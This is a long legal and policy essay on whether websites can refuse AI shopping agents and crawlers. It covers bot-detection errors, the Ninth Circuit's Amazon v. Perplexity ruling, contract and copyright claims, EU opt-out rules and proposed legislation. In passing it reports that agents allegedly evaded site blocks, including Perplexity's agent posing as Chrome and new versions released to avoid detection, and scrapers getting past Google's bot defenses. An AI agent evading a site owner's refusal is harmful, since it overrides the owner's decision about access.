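Companies that sell bot detection publish much more about the bots they catch than about the people they block by mistake. Even a small error rate can matter, because a shop may have many more human visitors than agents. If 100,000 people and 1,000 agents visit, a filter that stops 90% of the agents and 0.5% of the people blocks 900 agents and 500 people. Starting in Precursor's monitoring mode is sensible because it lets a site see what the system would detect before those detections count against anyone.

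Some people are more likely than others to be among the 500. Image puzzles exclude blind visitors unless the site offers an alternative, and behavioral checks may flag people who navigate with a keyboard or voice software because they don't move the mouse and click in the usual way. People who rely on agents because they find websites hard to use lose access when a site blocks agents, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

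Galilee and colleagues describe one way to reduce these errors, a scheme that Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that knows a customer, perhaps from her purchases, gives her an anonymous token. Her agent can then show another site the token as evidence that somebody has vouched for it. This helps established customers most, and a person with no purchase history may still get the puzzle.

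Archives and researchers also lose access. Chowdhury cites Longpre and colleagues' warning that publishers who use robots.txt against commercial training crawlers often exclude archive and research crawlers too. Edge blocking can make this worse, since an archive's crawler is automated and requests many pages. A university project that Cloudflare hasn't verified may look like a commercial scraper.

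Lost traffic is the best-measured side effect of blocking AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) estimates that news publishers lost 7% of their traffic after blocking them. They compared large publishers that had blocked AI crawlers with others that had not yet done so or never did. Their estimate for human browsing is less certain, so the loss of human readers could be smaller. They suspect that people visited less because AI answers mentioned the publishers less often.

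Their study counts a ban in robots.txt as blocking, and its main analysis ends in May 2024, before Google introduced AI summaries in search and before most people could use a shopping agent. So it doesn't measure what a shop loses by putting up a barrier today. A shop could lose more, since an agent may arrive ready to buy, or almost nothing if customers come back and order for themselves.

A careless setting can cause a loss much larger than 7%. In Cloudflare's September update, choosing "Block" instead of "Disallow" for training also shuts out the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft and Apple. Chowdhury puts Google's share of referral traffic from search engines and other sites at roughly 88%.

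### A large retailer and a volunteer project

A large retailer and a volunteer software project can use many of the same tools, but they have different reasons to and different amounts of time:

| Barrier | Large retailer | Volunteer project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge blocking | Can pay for detailed scoring and have staff test each rule | Gets basic controls free if it routes its traffic through Cloudflare |
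| Login or confirmation | Fits the checkout, where most customers have accounts anyway | Discourages readers and first-time contributors |
| Proof of work | Delays shoppers and hardly affects agents | Can keep a small server online during heavy crawling |
| Payment | Might suit bulk access to prices or reviews | Might cover hosting, if visitors have a way to pay |
| Mistaken blocks | Loses sales, but has a help desk | Loses contributors, and may never hear about it |

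According to Chowdhury, a publisher on Cloudflare's free plan can set separate rules for search, training and agents, and can ask for payment. A publisher that runs its own server has fewer options, though Chowdhury slightly overstates the gap by saying it "gets a text file". It can also install Anubis or set a rate limit, but neither tool can recognize a particular agent, and someone has to keep them running.

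Chowdhury's prototype checks signatures and terms on the site's own server and adds only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. A volunteer project is more likely to lack the time to install it, update it and answer people it has locked out than the computing power to run it. Using Cloudflare instead saves that time but gives one company a say in who may visit the site.

None of these barriers would have stopped the agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, because projects like it receive code through a hosting platform, not their own websites. Maintainers can restrict who may submit changes there, but allowing only past contributors also excludes every human newcomer.

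## Can a US site owner sue over an agent it has banned?

A site owner whose barriers fail can still sue, but the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), probably won't help against the provider of an agent that runs in the customer's own browser. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, reached that conclusion on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents. Contract law gives the owner a better claim, but mainly against its own customers.

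### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer, like Chrome. It has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. The Assistant shopped there anyway. Amazon's complaint, as summarized by the electronic evidence company HaystackID, alleges that the Assistant used Google Chrome's user-agent string. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own string, which Amazon could have used to block it. Amazon tried other blocks, and alleges that Perplexity released new versions of Comet to avoid detection. On 31 October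 2025, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, told Perplexity to stop its agents from "covertly" entering Amazon's websites (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity replied with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

Amazon sued four days later under the CFAA and California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way, and Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected.

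The order apparently never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused it the following week, just before it was due to start.

### Why the court treated the user as the visitor

To win under this part of the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or went beyond the access it had. It also had to prove that Perplexity obtained information that way and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The three judges decided the appeal on the word "accessed" alone. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and other law firms' summaries set out their reasoning, which has five steps:

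1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organization.
2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the Assistant itself can't be the one accessing Amazon.
3. Accessing a computer means entering it, or entering a part of it such as a folder or database. The court took this definition from the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*.
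4. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that machine and send instructions back to it.
5. Perplexity therefore doesn't enter Amazon's computers. The user does, with the Assistant's help.

The fourth step matters most. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whether it is the user's tool or Perplexity's, and "whoever" can include a corporation. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the shopping. That is true in an ordinary sense, since the user doesn't choose each click, but under the court's definition, giving directions isn't enough to count as access.

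The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is both a criminal law and a basis for private lawsuits, so a broad reading in Amazon's favor would also apply in prosecutions. The court worried that customers could then face criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. It doubted that Congress intended this for people shopping in their own accounts.

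The reasoning fits California's law, the CDAFA, less well. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the law's definition of access includes "causing input to" a computer's functions. The law also covers anyone who causes another person's computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions, so they arguably cause the input Amazon receives. The court accepted that the state definition may be broader but held that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and it again concluded that the user did.

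Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm money couldn't repair. It argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. The court found this too abstract, and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. It also found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks limited. It wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

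### What happened to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

Amazon had a precedent that seemed to fit. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. Facebook users gave it permission to use their accounts, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Power Ventures carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the decision meant that a platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords.

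Amazon's case against Perplexity looks much like Facebook's case against Power Ventures, but the 2026 panel found two differences. First, the court in the earlier case focused mostly on authorization and assumed, with little discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. Second, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

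The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The judge found that this did not amount to accessing Meta's servers. Comet's Assistant does more than the extension, since it clicks and places orders. But Perplexity's servers, like the extension, never contacted the site themselves, and the panel treated this as decisive.

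*Power Ventures* is still good law, so a cease-and-desist letter can end a company's authorization to access a site. The letter doesn't help the site owner if the company itself never accesses the site.

### What the court left open

The court kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

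ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss. The court also expressly left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges only estimated Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and a fuller record could change the result.

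Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the decision. A shop suing in New York or Texas could ask the judge there to read the law differently.

### Would a hosted agent get the same result?

The reasoning in the Perplexity decision probably doesn't extend to hosted agents, because with those the provider's machine communicates directly with the shop's. The decision rests mainly on the absence of such direct communication. The law firms Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that an agent built this way could lead to a different outcome.

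The provider could still argue that the user gave the order and that renting her a computer in a data center is no different from selling her one. In the 2008 *Cablevision* case, another appeals court accepted a similar argument in copyright law. Cablevision's customers could record television programs on machines in the company's own facilities, and the court decided that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. But *Power Ventures*, a CFAA case from the Ninth Circuit itself, supports the opposite conclusion.

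Suppose the shoe shop from earlier tells agent.example in writing to keep its hosted agent off the shop's site. The agent still reads product pages without logging in, and it still logs in to customers' accounts to place orders.

The shop has a weak CFAA claim over the product pages, because the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting publicly available data isn't access "without authorization". Its claim over the logins is stronger, because they take the agent behind a password and, under *Power Ventures*, the customers' consent doesn't override the shop's letter. The shop would still have to prove a $5,000 loss, perhaps from the cost of investigating and responding to the access.

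According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that from November 2024 a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. If so, Perplexity was using its own accounts rather than a customer's, and it would be hard to describe the user as the only visitor to Amazon's site.

Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. A company that follows this advice has a better defense under hacking law, and site owners will struggle to block its product.

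### Who is left to sue?

In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand if the company isn't responsible.

Goldman compares Amazon's case against Perplexity to *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). The facts are murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets, and the brokers ran it themselves. RMG kept helping, for example by passing their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Under the reasoning in Perplexity's case, perhaps Ticketmaster should only have been able to sue the brokers, or perhaps Amazon should also win against Perplexity, but under other laws.

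The decisions could be consistent if a software company becomes responsible once it does enough to help its users, but nobody knows how much is enough. Goldman expects courts to rule inconsistently and companies to spend a lot defending themselves.

A customer with an account normally has permission to enter it, and the Ninth Circuit said in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough, by itself, to violate the CFAA. But if Amazon closed her account and told her not to come back, sending an agent in through a new account might count as access without authorization, though the August decision doesn't address this.

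Suing customers would also be difficult. HaystackID points out that each case would depend on what one person told her agent and what the agent then did. Much of the record of this may be on the provider's servers. The customer may be able to export her chat history, but the shop might need a subpoena to get the agent's activity logs, and a federal privacy law generally stops covered providers from disclosing the content of communications in civil cases. A shop would close the customer's account rather than go through all this over one pair of shoes.

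### The case since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. According to MLex, it argued that the panel had failed to defer to the district court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September.

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the alleged contradiction concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's directly, the fourth step of the court's reasoning would fail and the hacking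 claims could revive.

Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up stating that continued access "by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. A pop-up is a weak barrier but quite useful evidence, because a customer who has seen it can't easily claim later that she didn't know the rule. Meta can't easily claim ignorance either, because Amazon had asked it to remove Amazon from Muse and Meta had declined.

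### What each claim requires

State law governs contract and most torts, so the details vary. The table gives the usual requirements, using California's version of the state claims:

| Claim | What the owner must prove | Most promising against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA | Intentional access without authorization or beyond it; information obtained; $5,000 of loss within a year | Providers of hosted agents that log in |
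| CDAFA | Knowing access, or causing access, without permission; some damage or loss | The same providers |
| Breach of contract | A contract with the defendant; the owner kept its side or had an excuse; a breach; resulting harm | Customers who accepted the terms |
| Interference with contract | A contract with a customer; the provider knew of it and acted to cause a breach or disruption; that happened; resulting harm | Providers that have received a clear refusal |
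| Trespass to chattels | Intentional, unauthorized interference with the owner's computers; resulting damage or impairment | Operators of heavy crawlers |
| Circumvention of access controls | A copyrighted work; a technical measure that effectively controls access to it; the defendant bypassed the measure without authority; injury to the owner | Scrapers that defeat a real barrier |

### Breach of contract

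It is usually easy for a shop to show that a customer broke its terms by sending an AI agent, if the terms forbid agents and she clicked to accept them when she opened her account. It is much harder to show that the shop lost anything if, for example, the agent bought her a pair of shoes at full price.

The provider may never have agreed to the site's terms. Courts in California are reluctant to enforce terms linked at the bottom of a page unless the visitor actually knew about them, or the site displayed them clearly and the visitor did something to accept. After a cease-and-desist letter, the provider knows about the terms but hasn't necessarily accepted them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York held that a company had accepted a website's terms by returning for data every day after it had seen them. A shop could make the same argument about a provider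 whose hosted agents keep coming back after a letter. The argument is weaker for a local agent, because the customer is arguably the one coming back.

An agent might also click "I agree" itself. Federal law allows software to form a contract for a person if the software's action is legally attributable to that person. The customer could therefore be bound by terms she never saw, while the company that built the agent is not.

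The terms also have to cover the visit. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its case against the scraping company Bright Data, because Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid collecting public data while logged out. A shop whose terms only govern account use would have the same difficulty with an agent that just looks at products without logging in.

Copyright law can also override a contract claim that amounts to a private ban on copying. The social network X lost to Bright Data in May 2024 partly for this reason. This should matter more to a publisher than to a shop or a bank, since a rule against logging in or buying has little to do with copying.

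Contract claims can succeed even when hacking claims under the CFAA fail. LinkedIn lost to the data company hiQ on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. But hiQ was itself a LinkedIn user, and an agent provider that works only through its customers' accounts may not count as a user of the site.

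A claim for interference with contract could fill this gap. Wilson Sonsini lists it among the claims the court left open. The owner needs a contract only with the customer, and must show that the provider knowingly disrupted it. On the facts reported so far, Amazon would have a good initial case against Meta, because Amazon's terms forbid the agent and Meta refused a direct request to keep it away. Amazon would still have to prove harm, and Meta could answer that its users decide where to shop.

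### Trespass to chattels

Chattels are movable property, which includes a server. The leading California case, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), concerned a former Intel employee who sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel told him to stop, and he evaded its attempts to block him. The state's supreme court still ruled for him, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor stopped them from working properly. The court did not treat the time staff spent reading and blocking the emails as harm to the computers.

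This test is hard to meet when the complaint is about what an agent does rather than how much traffic it sends. A claim over the agent that tried to log in to Schwab 50 times a week would easily fail, as would a claim over an agent that sends a stranger a few unwanted emails or submits a single bad contribution to a software project.

Crawlers are a better target for a lawsuit. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge ordered an auction search company to stop crawling eBay's site, which it had been accessing about 100,000 times a day. The crawler used only a small share of eBay's capacity, but the judge was concerned that other companies would do the same if he allowed it. A volunteer project whose server fails under AI crawlers has stronger evidence of harm than eBay did, but to sue, it would have to find out who sent them and pay a lawyer.

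### Circumventing access controls

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Site owners like this claim because they can ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving how much they lost. The total could be very large for a scraper that has made millions of requests.

Robots.txt does not count as an access control, according to a December 2025 ruling in New York. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, had accused OpenAI of circumventing its robots.txt files by ignoring them. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign that asks people to keep off the grass but doesn't control access to the lawn. Ziff Davis could still pursue OpenAI for copying its articles.

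The same logic would defeat a claim based on almost any exclusion signal. Content Signals and agent-permissions.json state what the owner wants, but an agent can open the page without having to get past them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it closely follows the law's wording, under which a measure "effectively controls access" only if visitors need to supply some information, or go through some process, to get in.

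Reddit and Google have based their cases on barriers that do stop visitors. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It accused the data companies of getting past Google's bot defenses to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours. That December, Google sued SerpApi, alleging that it disguises automated searches as human ones to get past SearchGuard, Google's bot-detection system.

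A bot detector is much closer to a lock than robots.txt is, since it can refuse to serve the page. But both complaints face the difficulty that anyone can see Google's search results by typing a query, so the barrier restricts bulk access to a work more than it restricts access in general. Reddit has the added difficulty of relying on Google's barrier to protect posts that Reddit's users generally own.

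This law applies less well to shopping agents than to scrapers. A shop's photographs and product descriptions may be copyrighted, but prices are facts, and checkout buttons and bank balances are not creative works. An agent that logs in with its user's real password also may not be circumventing anything. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that using someone else's valid password did not bypass the password system, even though the system's owner had not approved. The shop would have a better case if the agent defeated a CAPTCHA to copy its whole catalog.

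## Should the law make refusals binding on agents?

US courts have given site owners few ways to enforce a refusal against an agent's provider, so a binding rule would probably have to come from legislation. A law that let every site turn away every agent would protect banks and volunteer projects, but it would also let Amazon shut out price comparison tools and reporters. A better law would probably require providers to identify their agents and require large sites to give a good reason for refusing them. The European Union already makes a site's refusal binding when it concerns copying, but that rule doesn't cover shopping.

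### The EU's opt-out from text and data mining

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightholder hasn't expressly reserved that use. The directive defines mining to include any automated technique for analyzing text and data "in order to generate information" (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). A company that copies a page despite a valid reservation can't rely on this exception and may be infringing copyright.

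For content on the web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of a proper reservation, but courts disagree about what that covers. In the main German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his pictures while building an AI training dataset. The photo agency's website barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that the Hamburg appeal court thought this wording was broad enough to cover the copying but was not in the machine-readable form that German law requires.

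A lower court had suggested in 2024 that plain language might be enough. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that the appeal court called the question disputed and described the requirement as open to any technology. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal in September and is due to rule on 17 December 2026 (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). If the same question arose over an AI agent that can read English, it would be odd to call an English sentence unreadable by that agent.

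Courts have accepted robots.txt more readily, but not in every case. A Budapest appeal court treated it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In a case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient reservation. Anyone who refuses agents by listing their names could have the same problem. Lawenda notes that national laws also differ, with Polish law calling for metadata as well as a machine-readable format and Slovak law requiring no particular form.

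LAION also won because it could use a separate exception for scientific research, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Rightholders can't opt out of that exception. EU law therefore already limits the right to refuse when the use is for scientific research, which is relevant to any similar law on agents.

### The code of practice and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A code of practice published in July 2025 spells out how. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to comply with other widely adopted machine-readable protocols. They also promise not to get around technical measures such as paywalls. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

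The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. A publisher that wants compensation still has to sue for copyright infringement in a national court.

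Lawenda points out that following the code doesn't prove that a company has complied with copyright law. The Commission consulted on which protocols companies should recognize but had published no list by October 2026. So robots.txt is the only format the code itself clearly names, even though it cannot express most of what a third party might want to tell an agent.

### Why it doesn't reach purchases or messages

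A reservation withdraws permission to copy, so it has no effect on acts that don't need that permission. An agent that compares shoes might be "mining" a shop's product descriptions, since it analyzes text to generate information, and the reservation might then restrict what the agent copies. But ordering the shoes, emailing a stranger and transferring money are not uses of anyone's copyright.

The closest the EU has come to addressing agents is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot retrieves and reuses its news articles. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers training generally allowed under the text and data mining exception. Live retrieval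 may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot got around an effective barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses so much of the article's recognizable wording that the reader no longer needs the original. Merely reporting the facts in an article would be allowed.

Szpunar would also hold the chatbot's provider responsible when such use is inherent in its business model, or when the provider hasn't taken credible steps to prevent it. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, treated the user as the one visiting Amazon. The two approaches rest on different laws, but Szpunar's shows that a legislature could make the provider responsible for what its product does at a user's request. The judges in his case have yet to rule and don't have to follow him.

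Even a legal right to refuse may be of little use to those who would lose too much by refusing. In a second opinion that month, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar wrote that publishers must remain able to refuse the use of their work. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the Google opinion rests on the assumption that publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. The objection seems fair for Google, whose search engine sends publishers most of their visitors, but it applies less to a shopping agent with few users.

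### Who writes the opt-outs?

The EU rule assumes that each rightholder decides whether to opt out. Marcin Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, tested this in October 2026. He crawled 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites for signals that refuse AI training, then compared each site's robots.txt with the templates that hosting companies and online shop platforms use, to work out who had written the refusal.

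Only 45,837 of the sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

One company explains most of the difference. Shoptet, which runs online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' files around late August 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to the other countries' rates. The following table shows how much depends on whether a setting starts on or off:

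| Platform or service | Setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IdoSell | On unless the shop changes it | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the shop changes it | 60% to 67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.2% |

These figures probably understate how many sites opt out. Lawenda took his lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear in it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Platform defaults made up only 30% of the opt-outs in that sample, compared with 71% on the list. Defaults still matter a great deal, but the 78% figure for the Czech Republic may also be too high.

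It is also uncertain what share of the files owners wrote themselves. Software appeared to have generated 43% of the files that seemed to belong to a single site.

### Does a default express anyone's choice?

A default may still match the owner's wishes. A shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page might be glad that nobody may train on her photographs. But only about 1% of the Shoptet shops had a line permitting all uses. Most owners have probably never thought about it, and it's hard to believe that so few would want such a line if asked.

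German courts have accepted refusals made on someone else's behalf when the two parties had a real relationship. The Hamburg appeal court attributed the photo agency's reservation to the photographer whose pictures the agency licensed. LG München I (2025), a Munich judgment, describes a more careful arrangement, in which the music rights manager GEMA changed its contract with members in 2022 to let it declare reservations for them. A shop platform that preselects a box has a much weaker claim to speak for its customers, and Lawenda considers the legal status of such defaults open.

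Sometimes the owner of a work doesn't control the site that hosts it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied a public dataset of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. Many images are stored on servers that belong to neither the artist nor the website that displays them, so a robots.txt file there may not reflect anyone's wishes about the image. Among English-language samples from the 50 largest sources, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

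If a default setting makes a shop refuse agents without knowing it, the shop loses sales, whereas it loses very little by unknowingly refusing AI training. A platform with its own shopping agent would also have an obvious reason to turn on refusals of other companies' agents by default. It would therefore make sense for a law to count a refusal of agents only if the site's owner actively chose it. Lawenda suggests asking owners to choose when they set up a site. Cloudflare already asks new customers whether to block AI crawlers.

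### Laws on bots, calls and payments

Several existing laws already require automated visitors or callers to identify themselves or respect a refusal, but each covers only part of what agents do:

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Better Online Ticket Sales Act (2016) | Nobody may get around controls that enforce limits on ticket purchases | Everything except event tickets |
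| California's bot disclosure law (2018) | Nobody may use a bot that poses as human to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote | An agent that quietly buys from a website |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that deal directly with people must be recognizable as AI, unless it is obvious | A shop's server, which is not a person |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | Callers need consent for most calls that use an artificial voice | Websites and email |
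| US CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Senders of commercial email must stop within 10 business days of a request | The first message, and anything noncommercial |

The ticket law is the closest US model for shops. A bill called the Stopping Grinch Bots Act would have extended the same approach to other online retail, and could have stopped somebody like Victor from getting around a limit on popular shoes. Congress did not pass the versions introduced in 2018 and 2021. Enforcement of the ticket law has been slow. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in 2021, more than four years after the law passed, against three New York brokers. They faced about $31 million in penalties but paid $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

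The phone law is much better for ordinary people, who can sue for $500 per call without proving any loss, though they still have to find out who called. It shows that a legislature can make a refusal enforceable even for someone without a website.

Other laws protect the user's right to send software. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a bank must let a licensed company start payments from a customer's online account if the customer agrees. The company must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank may refuse the company access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to the regulator. If an unauthorized payment goes through, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

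US customers have a weaker right. A 2010 law entitles them, or an agent acting for them, to their own financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote detailed rules for this in 2024 but reopened them the next year. Those rules covered access to data, not moving money. American banks can therefore lawfully refuse a type of access that European banks have had to accept, though European banks must give it only to licensed companies, not to any agent with the customer's password.

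### Amazon and its critics

When its dispute with Perplexity became public in November 2025, Amazon argued that apps that shop for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. It compared them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and travel agencies, which work with airlines. This position is reasonable because a shop must handle the returns, complaints and fraud that an agent's orders may bring.

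But Amazon also uses an agent to shop on other retailers' sites, through its "Buy for Me" feature, as Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, an essay for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Amazon is also large enough that its refusals affect the whole market.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a court brief with Mozilla and three other organizations that giving websites a veto would harm competition. Companies have used hacking law against comparison shopping tools for decades. In 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of Friendly, a browser that let people change how Facebook looked. The brief warns that websites could use the same power against password managers and screen readers. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Mozilla makes a browser and another signatory represents companies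 that collect web data, but the examples are still real.

The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, focuses on journalism and research. Researchers at New York University gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them, and Meta threatened legal action. A survey of 167 researchers found that more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, stalled or redirected, and over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit. If a cease-and-desist letter were enough to create liability, a company could send one to anyone investigating it.

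The objections in both briefs are to a criminal hacking law, so they don't all apply to a civil rule with modest penalties. A developer might accept the risk of a fine but not of prison. Still, the survey suggests that fear of being sued is enough to stop some research, and a general right to refuse would increase that fear unless it had an exception.

Wu proposes that an agent's provider should normally inherit its user's permission to enter a site, wherever the agent runs. The site could overcome this presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes. If a customer asks an agent to buy shoes, for example, the provider couldn't also use her login to collect prices for its own business. Sites could still close accounts, sue for breach of contract and block agents with technical measures.

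This test is more sensible than one that depends on which computer the software runs on. Its weakness is that it depends only on whether the agent was loyal to its user. Victor's agent, which reserves all the popular shoes, would pass because it is loyal to Victor. Wu's test also depends on instructions the shop never sees, though he argues that server records and the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit would make up for this. That may be true for Amazon, but a small shop can't afford a lawsuit.

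### A general right to exclude

The simplest law would let anyone refuse agents for any reason and make a provider pay a fixed sum for each visit in which its agent ignored the refusal. Claimants would not have to prove a loss, a requirement that now defeats many claims. A volunteer project could use the law as easily as a bank could.

Breaches would be hard to detect because shops often can't recognize agents. A regulator could run its own tests, as auditors do for Global Privacy Control, but these wouldn't show how many times a provider's product had visited a given shop. The shop would struggle to claim its fixed sum, so regulators' fines would probably matter more than shops' claims.

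The provider would pay those fines, but much of the harm from the rule would fall on customers. Suppose Amazon refused every agent that compares its prices with other shops'. Customers could still compare prices by hand, but most people wouldn't check six shops to save $4. Anyone who wanted to use an agent to investigate Amazon's pricing would also need Amazon's permission.

These objections are strongest when the refusals come from large companies. Competition isn't harmed when a woman refuses emails from AI agents, or when a volunteer declines to review code that no human has read. The law could reasonably give private individuals and small projects a general right to exclude agents, since their refusals do little harm to others and having to justify each one would be a heavy burden.

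### A duty only to identify

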